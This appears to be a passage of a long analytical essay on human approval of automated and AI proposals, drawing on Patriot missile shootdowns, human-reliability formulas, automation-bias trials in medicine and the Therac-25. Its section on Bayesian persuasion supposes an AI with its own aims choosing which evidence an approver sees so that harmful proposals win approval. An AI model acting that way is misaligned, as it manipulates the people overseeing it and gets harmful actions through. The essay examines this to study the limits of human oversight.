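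Other accounts of the shootdown differ on whether anyone meant to fire. US Central Command, which ran the war, said in a summary that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the Navy, gives an account closer to Hawley's, in which the operator ordered the units to switch to operating mode and the system engaged automatically a few seconds later. But a later CNA report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, says the operator approved a recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". No human took the reserved decision if Hawley is right, while a human took it on bad evidence if Central Command is right. Unlike Hawley, both Central Command and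 CNA say the system mistook the aircraft itself for a missile.

According to Central Command's summary, one battery reported a missile to the command centre, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and the same software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If the track came from interference between radars, the second battery may have helped to produce it before confirming it.

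Independent evidence was available from an E-3, a radar surveillance aircraft, which was tracking both F/A-18s in White's flight and reporting them as friendly. According to CNA, Patriot was also tracking them, but it listed them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with those from the E-3. The operator had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the track data before giving the order. This failure is closer to automation bias in the strict sense than the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew had almost nothing else to consult. However, it is unclear how much the operator could have found in a few seconds, since the software had not connected the tracks.

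An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What a hostile label was worth

Even a far more accurate Patriot would have given its crews unreliable warnings, because real missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, which it rounded to 4,000 friendly objects for each hostile one.

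Suppose that the system recognises every real missile and mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. That second figure is invented, since nobody has published the true one. For each real missile there are then 4,000 friendly aircraft, of which four get a hostile label. The crews see five hostile labels, and four of them are false. In symbols, if *f* is the share of friendly aircraft that the system mislabels, the chance that a hostile label is correct is

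1 / (1 + 4,000 × *f*)

which is 1/5 when *f* is 0.001. The result depends heavily on *f*:

| Friendly aircraft mislabelled | False labels for each real missile | Share of hostile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

How often a hostile label is right depends just as heavily on the traffic. If missiles and friendly aircraft were equally common, a system that mislabelled one aircraft in 1,000 would be right about 99.9 percent of the time when it labelled a track hostile. The equipment, the criteria and the symbol on the screen would be the same as in the case where four labels in five are false. A crew cannot tell from the symbol which situation they are in, because the label reflects how well the track fits a pattern but not how common such threats are.

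Experience would not have taught them either. At one false label per 1,000 sorties, there would have been 41 in the whole war, spread over about 60 Patriot units. Most crews would have seen one or none, so a crew that saw one would usually have had no earlier case to compare it with.

The calculation is rough. One sortie can give several batteries a chance to make a mistake, and the Board thought that the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. The ratio also changes by the hour, so a ballistic missile label is more likely to be correct just after another sensor has detected a launch. For the label that the Tornado received, 4,000 to one was probably too favourable, because all nine of the real threats were ballistic missiles and the Board's summary mentions no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile.

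A crew who knew the label had a one-in-five chance of being right might still have fired, since a one-in-five chance that a missile is heading for them is serious. But they would have had a much stronger reason to use any spare seconds to check the label.

The sources give different error rates for Patriot in the war because they count different things. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, which makes 18 percent of them mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. It includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired and Patriot did not. The Defense Science Board also lists three incidents but explains that Patriot fired in two. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* called White's death the third known time that Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy,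 presumably also counting the F-16. Hawley's 18 percent is the better measure of how often Patriot shot at its own side. Neither percentage measures how often Patriot's labels were false, because both leave out every false label on which nobody fired.

### Whether more control would have helped

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought the problem had begun decades earlier. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first nuclear missiles of a world war at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among many friendly aircraft, where misidentification is far more likely. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but changed its mind after Patriot seemed to do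 well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. It then reduced its crews' training and experience.

Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had a stake in being proved right. But the Army's own board also criticised the training as rote drill, and the Defense Science Board agreed that operators had learned to trust the software in conditions that did not suit it. *Machine Failing* accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that seasoned crews would have done much better, because they too would have had very little time or information to overrule the system. That seems right about the F/A-18's ghost track but less convincing about the Tornado, where knowing the system's weakness would itself have been useful information.

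The Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", along with new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, share tracks properly between air defence systems, and fix Mode 4, which had performed badly in exercises for years. People who cite the report as a case for keeping a human in the loop tend to quote only the recommendation on operator involvement.

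Control alone does not help a crew tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. In the earlier example, only one of the five hostile labels was correct. A crew with full authority but no information beyond the label can fire at all five and hit four friendly aircraft, hold fire and let the missile through, or guess among them. If an independent check clears nine in ten friendly aircraft and never clears a missile, the expected number of false labels drops from 4 to 0.4, and about 71 percent of the remaining labels are correct. A computer could apply this check as well as a person. A human adds something when the useful knowledge was never programmed in, such as the fact that the battery's communications gear was missing or that the track was descending towards a friendly runway.

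What happened after the Tornado shootdown supports this. White died under a procedure that gave people more control than before. The Air Force then took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and reserved it for controllers who could see more of the airspace. Those controllers had better information, but Hawley points out that asking them for permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. No more Patriots were launched in the war, and luckily no more missiles needed to be stopped.

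In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger battalion control room modelled on an Aegis ship's. Its air defence branch had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. Hawley, whose team evaluated the test, reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions leading to them were still "all-too-frequent". He also found that the test crews had not been properly trained, so the test is weak evidence of how well the new control room would work with trained crews.

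### The Army's habits and the Navy's

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer nearly the same choices, from identifying tracks by hand to firing without human action, but Kahn and colleagues found that the two services used them very differently. 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Its crews were so used to trusting the system that, in some of the 2003 incidents, an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track while the system was in semi-automatic mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look.

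The same manual adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume an enemy. So under a deadline, the sceptical service and the trusting one have much the same rule. Kahn and colleagues conclude that disasters have happened under both approaches, and cite the Vincennes as an example under the Navy's. A handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer, particularly because the ships and the batteries had different jobs, crews and surroundings.

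A more recent accident suggests that extra people help little when their sources of information fail. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, defending a carrier group in the Red Sea from Houthi attack, mistook two returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles. They shot one down, and the missile they fired at the other passed a plane length or two behind it. Both airmen from the first jet survived. The Navy's investigation, as reported in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing on and off. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was out. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him get back on track.

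The investigators still judged that he had been wrong to fire, given everything available to him, and they blamed weak procedures and too little practice with the rest of the group. Bad information was therefore only part of the cause in the Gettysburg case. But a full control room of trained people had made the same inference as the crew that shot down the Tornado, that an aircraft which does not answer is a threat, and they too did not know that some equipment had failed.

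### The case for automatic fire

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage or death. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Those missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets than the Scuds of 1991. Even so, a single miss can be deadly. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software kept it from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

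Close human control is hardly practical against such targets, because the steps of an engagement are too many and too fast, and a salvo would overwhelm an operator who had to approve each shot. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary there, and he also considers too little trust in the machine an error. In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian missile attack on Al Udeid air base without casualties, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). That account does not include the mode the batteries were in.

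People without such machines make the same kind of mistake. CNA attributes 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main fighting of 2003 to friendly fire, which often happened because someone misidentified a target. In one case, American attack pilots killed at least ten Marines near a bridge in Nasiriyah after hearing that no friendly forces were there.

The Army's later air defence manual, as Brookings quotes it, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a human decides whether to fire. It says crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Because the system's label determines whether a human decides, this rule protects an aircraft only if the system recognises it as an aircraft. The rule would not by itself have protected the Tornado, which Patriot had labelled an anti-radiation missile, or White, whose battery was shooting at a ballistic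 missile that was not there.

That weakness will matter most when many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air together, as the Board expected in future wars. On 1 March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) did not name the weapon or the cause, so the incident is not evidence against Patriot or automation. A crew facing both missiles and friendly aircraft cannot distrust every missile label, though the 2003 numbers would have justified doing so, or trust every one, though a salvo would require it.

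## Which errors an approver can catch

With more care, the crew of the Vincennes might well have caught their error, because the aircraft's true altitude was on the adviser's console. More care is unlikely to have helped the Patriot crew, because nothing on their screen at that moment would have shown that the Tornado was not a threat.

A short formula captures the difference. Let *q* be the share of bad proposals that arrive with a situation picture that hides the fault. Let *c* be the share of the other bad proposals that the approver catches. The approver catches none of the hidden faults, so the overall catch rate is

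*c* × (1 − *q*)

If the information the AI supplies hides the fault in 80 of 100 bad proposals, only 20 look wrong. An approver who catches 90 percent of those 20 will stop 18 bad proposals, a catch rate of 18 percent. The table gives the rate for other invented values.

| Share of faults hidden (*q*) | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 72% | 80% |
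| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 18% | 20% |

More time, more sleep and warnings about automation bias raise *c*. When *q* is 0.8, they can lift the catch rate from 18 percent to at most 20 percent. Independent evidence lowers *q*. If it halves *q* to 0.4 and *c* stays the same, the approver catches 54 percent of errors.

The boundary between the two quantities depends partly on what the approver knows. The same Patriot display could give a crew reason for doubt only if they knew the system's weakness. Teaching people a system's particular weaknesses therefore lowers *q*, while telling them to concentrate only raises *c*.

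An organisation can easily mistake *c* for the catch rate. If it tests approvers by planting errors that show up on the screen, it doesn't learn how often they catch errors that don't. It may then greatly underestimate how many bad proposals get through. If a system makes 10 bad proposals in every 1,000, one gets through when approvers catch 90 percent of them, but about eight get through when they catch 18 percent.

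Nuclear engineers have used an equivalent formula since 1983. Their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how likely a second human action is to fail after an earlier one has failed. If *k* is the second action's ordinary chance of failure and *a* is the degree of dependence between the two actions, the second action's chance of failure rises to *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. Its chance of success is (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*), which is the catch-rate formula with different letters. THERP sets *a* at 5, 14.3 or 50 percent for low, moderate or high dependence, and at 100 percent for complete dependence. At these four levels, an action that succeeds 90 percent of the time on its own would succeed 85.5, 77, 45 or 0 percent of the time after an earlier failure.

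*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for those percentages, although engineers have used them for four decades. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20 to 100 percent. Dependence was lower when the two actions used different areas of the control interface, which fits the idea that separate sources help. But each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the students were carrying out successive steps of a procedure, not checking somebody else's work.

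Drawing on a literature review and work for a British nuclear operator, Watson and Sides (2018) report in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. One cause of failure they list is designing the task so that the first person passes information to the second before the check. The second person then expects to see what the first one saw, and misses the error. Some definitions of an independent check prevent this by separating the two people in time and place, or by forbidding the first to mention what the second should find. An approver who reads an AI's recommendation and summary before looking at anything else is likewise told what to expect before checking.

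### The prosecutor and the judge

So far *q* has been a fixed number, as it would be if the faults were accidents. If a system has aims of its own and chooses what the approver sees, *q* depends on its choices. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows with a courtroom example that discounting the evidence can achieve little, even when the approver is intelligent and knows the system's aims.

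A prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants correct verdicts and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and tests to run, but he must by law report the full result honestly.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. The model assumes that she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, but the prosecutor could avoid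 the tie by incriminating very slightly fewer innocent people.

The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Still, she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The evidence leads her to convict all 30 guilty defendants, but also 30 innocent ones.

Under an approval rule, the AI is in the prosecutor's position and the approver is in the judge's. Of 100 proposed actions, 30 are sound and 70 are harmful. The approver consents to 60, half of them harmful, and stops the other 40. In the catch-rate formula, *c* is 1, because she misses nothing that the evidence reveals, and *q* is 3/7. Her catch rate is 57 percent, but refusing everything would have caught all 70 harmful proposals and made her right just as often. A catch rate therefore means little without the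 number of good proposals that the approver refused.

Most deployed systems presumably make more good proposals than bad ones. If 70 percent of the proposals were sound, an approver who consents whenever a proposal is more likely to be good than bad would approve all of them without evidence, and the system would gain nothing by persuading her. Persuasion matters if she requires more than 70 percent confidence, as she should when a bad action would do much more harm than a missed opportunity.

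### What the model assumes

The result depends on strong assumptions. The approver must know how the system chose the evidence and share its estimate of how common bad proposals are. The system must commit to a method of gathering evidence before seeing the findings, and then report them truthfully. The requirements on the system are roughly realistic for prosecutors, because the US Supreme Court requires them to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. An AI model that treats thousands of cases the same way has in effect committed to a method, but its approvers seldom know what the method is.

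If the system cannot commit to a method, it can do no better against a rational approver than it does in the model, so the 60 percent is an upper limit. But if the approver does not know the method and takes the evidence at face value, that limit no longer applies, and she can end up worse off than with no evidence. This cannot happen in the model, because a rational approver would ignore evidence that made her decisions worse. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

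*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the model from one defendant and one verdict to a human who has to judge several yes-or-no facts, advised by an AI whose objective is to get as many "yes" answers as possible. The human gets no more facts right than by guessing from known frequencies, unless the facts are related to one another. The paper constructs a case with six related facts in which the human gets 26 percent more right than by guessing, and proves that the gain can never exceed 50 percent. A badly aligned adviser can thus be somewhat better than none, at least for a human who understands exactly how it chooses its advice.

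### What an approver can do about it

In the courtroom model, a judge who gathers even a little evidence of her own after hearing the prosecutor makes better decisions. She is undecided about each incriminated defendant, so any real information helps. If she uses a test that is right 80 percent of the time on the 60 incriminated defendants, she judges 48 of them correctly. She already knows that the other 40 are innocent, so she is right about 88 of the 100 defendants.

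That assumes the prosecutor did not expect the test. If he knows about it and plans his investigation accordingly, he can obtain at most about 43 convictions in 100, down from 60, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, the same as with her own test and no prosecutor. His evidence still adds nothing to her accuracy, but it no longer reduces it. The whole improvement over 70 percent comes from her test, which he does not control.

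The judge can also announce a stricter standard and keep to it. The prosecutor then needs stronger evidence to win convictions. The results below are for the approval version, with 30 sound proposals in 100.

| Confidence the approver demands | Proposals approved | Harmful ones approved | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70% |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90% |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97% |
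| Certainty | 30 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the system discloses all its information because any doubt would lead to a refusal. Strictness can do more here than it does with accidental faults. When a sensor is broken, a strict approver refuses more proposals, but this doesn't fix the sensor. When a system is trying to get her approval and has better evidence, her strictness gives it an incentive to provide it, which lowers *q*.

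An approver who requires 90 percent confidence has to keep refusing even when she thinks a proposal is probably sound. At 60 percent confidence, she would do better in that one case to consent, but if the system can predict that she will give in, it has no incentive to show her more evidence. The evidence she requires may also not exist. Where the best available information leaves 20 percent doubt, a 90 percent standard blocks every sound proposal. That may be acceptable for deleting old files, but a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile could not demand near-certainty before firing.

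### Formal and real authority

An approver can lose control of decisions even when nobody is trying to mislead her. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. They use this distinction to explain why people with the right to decide often accept what their subordinates propose.

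In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. A superior who learns enough picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has learned enough, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it as long as their interests overlap somewhat. Some of the other projects would be disastrous, and she can't tell which. He then has real authority, although she could reverse him at any time.

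Say that the superior is informed in 20 percent of cases and the subordinate in 90 percent, independently of each other. There is a 70 percent chance that they prefer the same project, her favourite is worth 100 to her, and his is worth nothing to her when it differs. She really decides in 20 percent of cases, and he decides in 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8 percent neither knows enough and nothing happens. Her average result, before counting the cost of finding things out, is

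0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 0.7 × 100 = 70.4

If the approver refused everything she had not understood for herself, it would be 20. Rubber-stamping is clearly sensible for her, even though 30 percent of the proposals she approves this way are worthless to her. If extra work leaves her informed in only 5 percent of cases, he decides in about 86 percent, although the rules and her formal powers have not changed.

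Urgency, like overload, moves real authority to the subordinate. A superior who starts to investigate only after a proposal arrives must weigh each further check against the harm from delay. If little time is left, she makes a cursory check, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who first become involved when they receive the annual report, and by then usually have to accept it. Most people who approve AI proposals also become involved only when the proposal arrives.

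In the model, a human subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him puts less effort into finding good projects, so the boss has a reason to overrule him less often. An AI system probably would not reduce its effort when overruled, which removes one of the arguments for deferring to it. But its speed and volume make the approver's overload worse.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the theory to companies that use AI for management decisions. A system that sets the list of options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Some of that authority may belong to the vendor, because the company can change its prompts and procedures but not the training that shaped the model's preferences. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training, and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation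 when circumstances justified it.

The right to refuse still has some value to an uninformed superior. If her subordinate can supply proof she can verify, she can refuse every project until he has ruled out the harmful ones. A bare recommendation, or an explanation she must take on trust, is not enough. For AI in research, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that the approver must also be able to see the objections and ask for further checks.

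### Everyone relies on reports

The same argument may apply to almost anyone in authority. Commanders act on reports from scouts they never meet, judges did not see the crime, and ministers sign papers that their officials wrote. Aghion and Tirole point out that the president of a country really controls only a small number of the decisions made in the president's name. If relying on other people's information deprived someone of real authority, almost no one would have it, and a human who approves an AI's proposals would be no worse off than anyone else in charge.

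The objection is right that depending on others for information is not a problem in itself. An approver's ability to catch errors depends on whether the errors in the report and the proposal have a common cause, and on whether the approver can get information elsewhere. A judge also hears from a defence lawyer, who has a strong incentive to find what the prosecutor left out. If a commander's scouts and planners work separately, a planner's mistake does not cause the scouts to report that an occupied road is empty. A minister whose department writes both the proposal and the only briefing on it has a problem much like the AI approver's. The argument implies that this minister's formal authority gives only partial control over the decision, which seems correct, since Aghion and Tirole were writing about people.

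Human organisations also get some variety of opinion without planning for it, because people have different training and blind spots. AI models provide less variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters cuts the variance of the error by about 53 percent when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15 percent when it is 0.77.

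An approver cannot catch every error by taking a majority vote of several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions.

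Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If an approver asks a second AI about the first one's proposal, the second may therefore make the same mistakes, though it could still be useful if it has access to different records. None of these studies measured *q* in a real approval process.

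The objection still holds where the machine's information is better than any alternative. A pilot in thick cloud should trust the instruments over the sense of balance, and a radar operator who cannot see the missile has nothing better than the radar. An independent source can do harm if it is much less accurate than the system. If a system is right in 990 of 1,000 proposals and the approver's own source is wrong one time in ten, an approver who refuses whenever the two disagree stops 9 of the 10 bad proposals and 99 good ones. The arithmetic is the same as for Patriot's false labels, except that the false alarms now come from the approver's source. Her veto is worthwhile only if a bad approval does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That could easily be true of firing on a possible airliner, but it probably isn't true of routine office work.

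An approver in that position may be right to follow the machine nearly every time. But her approval then adds almost nothing to the machine's reliability, so her employer would be wrong to count her as a second safeguard when estimating how often the system will do harm.

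## Recommendations, defaults and repeated approval prompts

A radiologist who reads a mammogram unaided has to decide how suspicious it looks. If software has already suggested a rating, the radiologist can instead look for a reason to reject it, and accept it if they find none. This is easier, but a rushed or tired radiologist will approve more ratings, because they look less and find fewer reasons to reject them.

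The design of the approval step can also affect what gets approved. A default takes effect if the approver does nothing. In the Patriot missile system's automatic mode, for example, a launch goes ahead unless the operator stops it. If the system sorts a long list of cases, the approver may never reach those at the bottom. If refusing takes more work than approving, an approver in doubt has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the case.

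### A tool that makes refusal more work

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which picks out migrants' records, recommends an action for staff to consider and ranks the results by priority. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group learned this from training materials, after a year of freedom of information requests.

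The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator on how much the Home Office had to disclose, includes the department's reply. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters it in the main casework system. The regulator accepted all this, but it was ruling on disclosure and did not need to establish how well staff check the recommendations. In August 2025 the group filed a *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the same regulator, objecting among other things to "design nudges" towards acceptance. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, still lists IPIC among the Home Office's tools.

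Asking officials to explain rejections is reasonable, since the explanations could help the department correct its rules. Having to write one will seldom stop an official from rejecting an obvious mistake, but it is more likely to do so in doubtful cases, where the department presumably most needs human judgement. Neither the absence of targets nor the department's annual check, which samples the data and the rules, shows how often staff reject wrong recommendations.

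### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that volunteers using a computer aid in a flight simulation missed events the aid failed to flag. The volunteers also followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers who had only the instruments missed fewer events.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

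| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right but helped a good deal when it was wrong, though even the most experienced group got more than half of those ratings wrong. All the readers had the mammogram in front of them, so this is automation bias in the strict sense. The effect may not be the same size in a clinic, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. However, rarer errors might be easier to miss, since readers would have less reason to look for them.

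Wrong suggestions from language models can also mislead doctors, even those trained to check them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Each had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got error-free suggestions. The researchers put serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

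Those scores cover all six cases, and the second group received sound suggestions on three of them. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without advice. Correct advice made them far more likely to be right, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

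The follow-up to the Pakistan trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 doctors with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six suggestions. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion, averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is encouraging, but the errors were easier than usual for the three models to catch because the researchers had planted them. When a model makes a mistake unprompted, other models often make the same one.

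### Good advice that doctors turn down

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their answers. CORA's wrong answers were real mistakes rather than ones planted by the researchers. Readers can calculate from the published counts how the physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

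| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before advice | Physician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Wrong advice from CORA also did harm, and it might have done more if the physicians had not committed to an answer first. But CORA was right so often that the physicians' average rose by almost 12 points. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

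CORA's answers were right 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have been right more often if they had simply copied them. Departing from CORA's answer made the physicians right in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 where it was right. In 61 of those 67, the physician started with a wrong answer, saw CORA's right one and did not switch to it. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, but if following a wrong answer is more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a right one, the physicians' judgement did more good than harm.

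In an earlier trial, doctors made even less use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, too close to count as a difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

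Results from ordinary clinics are harder to interpret. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where a language model advised clinicians in 2024. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the records and judged the advice actively harmful in 115 cases. In 67 of these (58 percent), the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone after the advice. Clinicians left their notes unchanged 62 percent of the time, yet harmful advice still appeared in most of the final notes where it had been given, possibly because some of it matched what the clinician had already written.

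Some specialists resist wrong AI advice well. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings got worse because a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually noticed when the AI invented a finding, such as a feature not mentioned in the heart scan report. Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were copying the AI's assessments into their notes. Access to the evidence cannot fully explain this resistance, because although the pathologists and cardiologists could compare the AI's output with slides or test results, the radiologists also had their mammograms.

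### Habituation and the Therac-25

In most of these experiments, participants judged between six and fifty cases. People who approve decisions for a living see far more, and most of the warnings they get are false alarms. They pay less attention as the warnings repeat, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how programmers answer AI agents' requests, cites evidence of habituation from research on security warnings.

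The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When its software detected a fault it classed as minor, the machine paused, and the operator could press the P key to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain, according to *The Operator Interface*. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had also told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

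Another shortcut weakened a check made before treatment. Operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and typed them again at the console, and the machine allowed treatment only if the two matched. Operators complained that this took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy the treatment data by pressing the return key, which meant that the machine compared any value they copied with itself.

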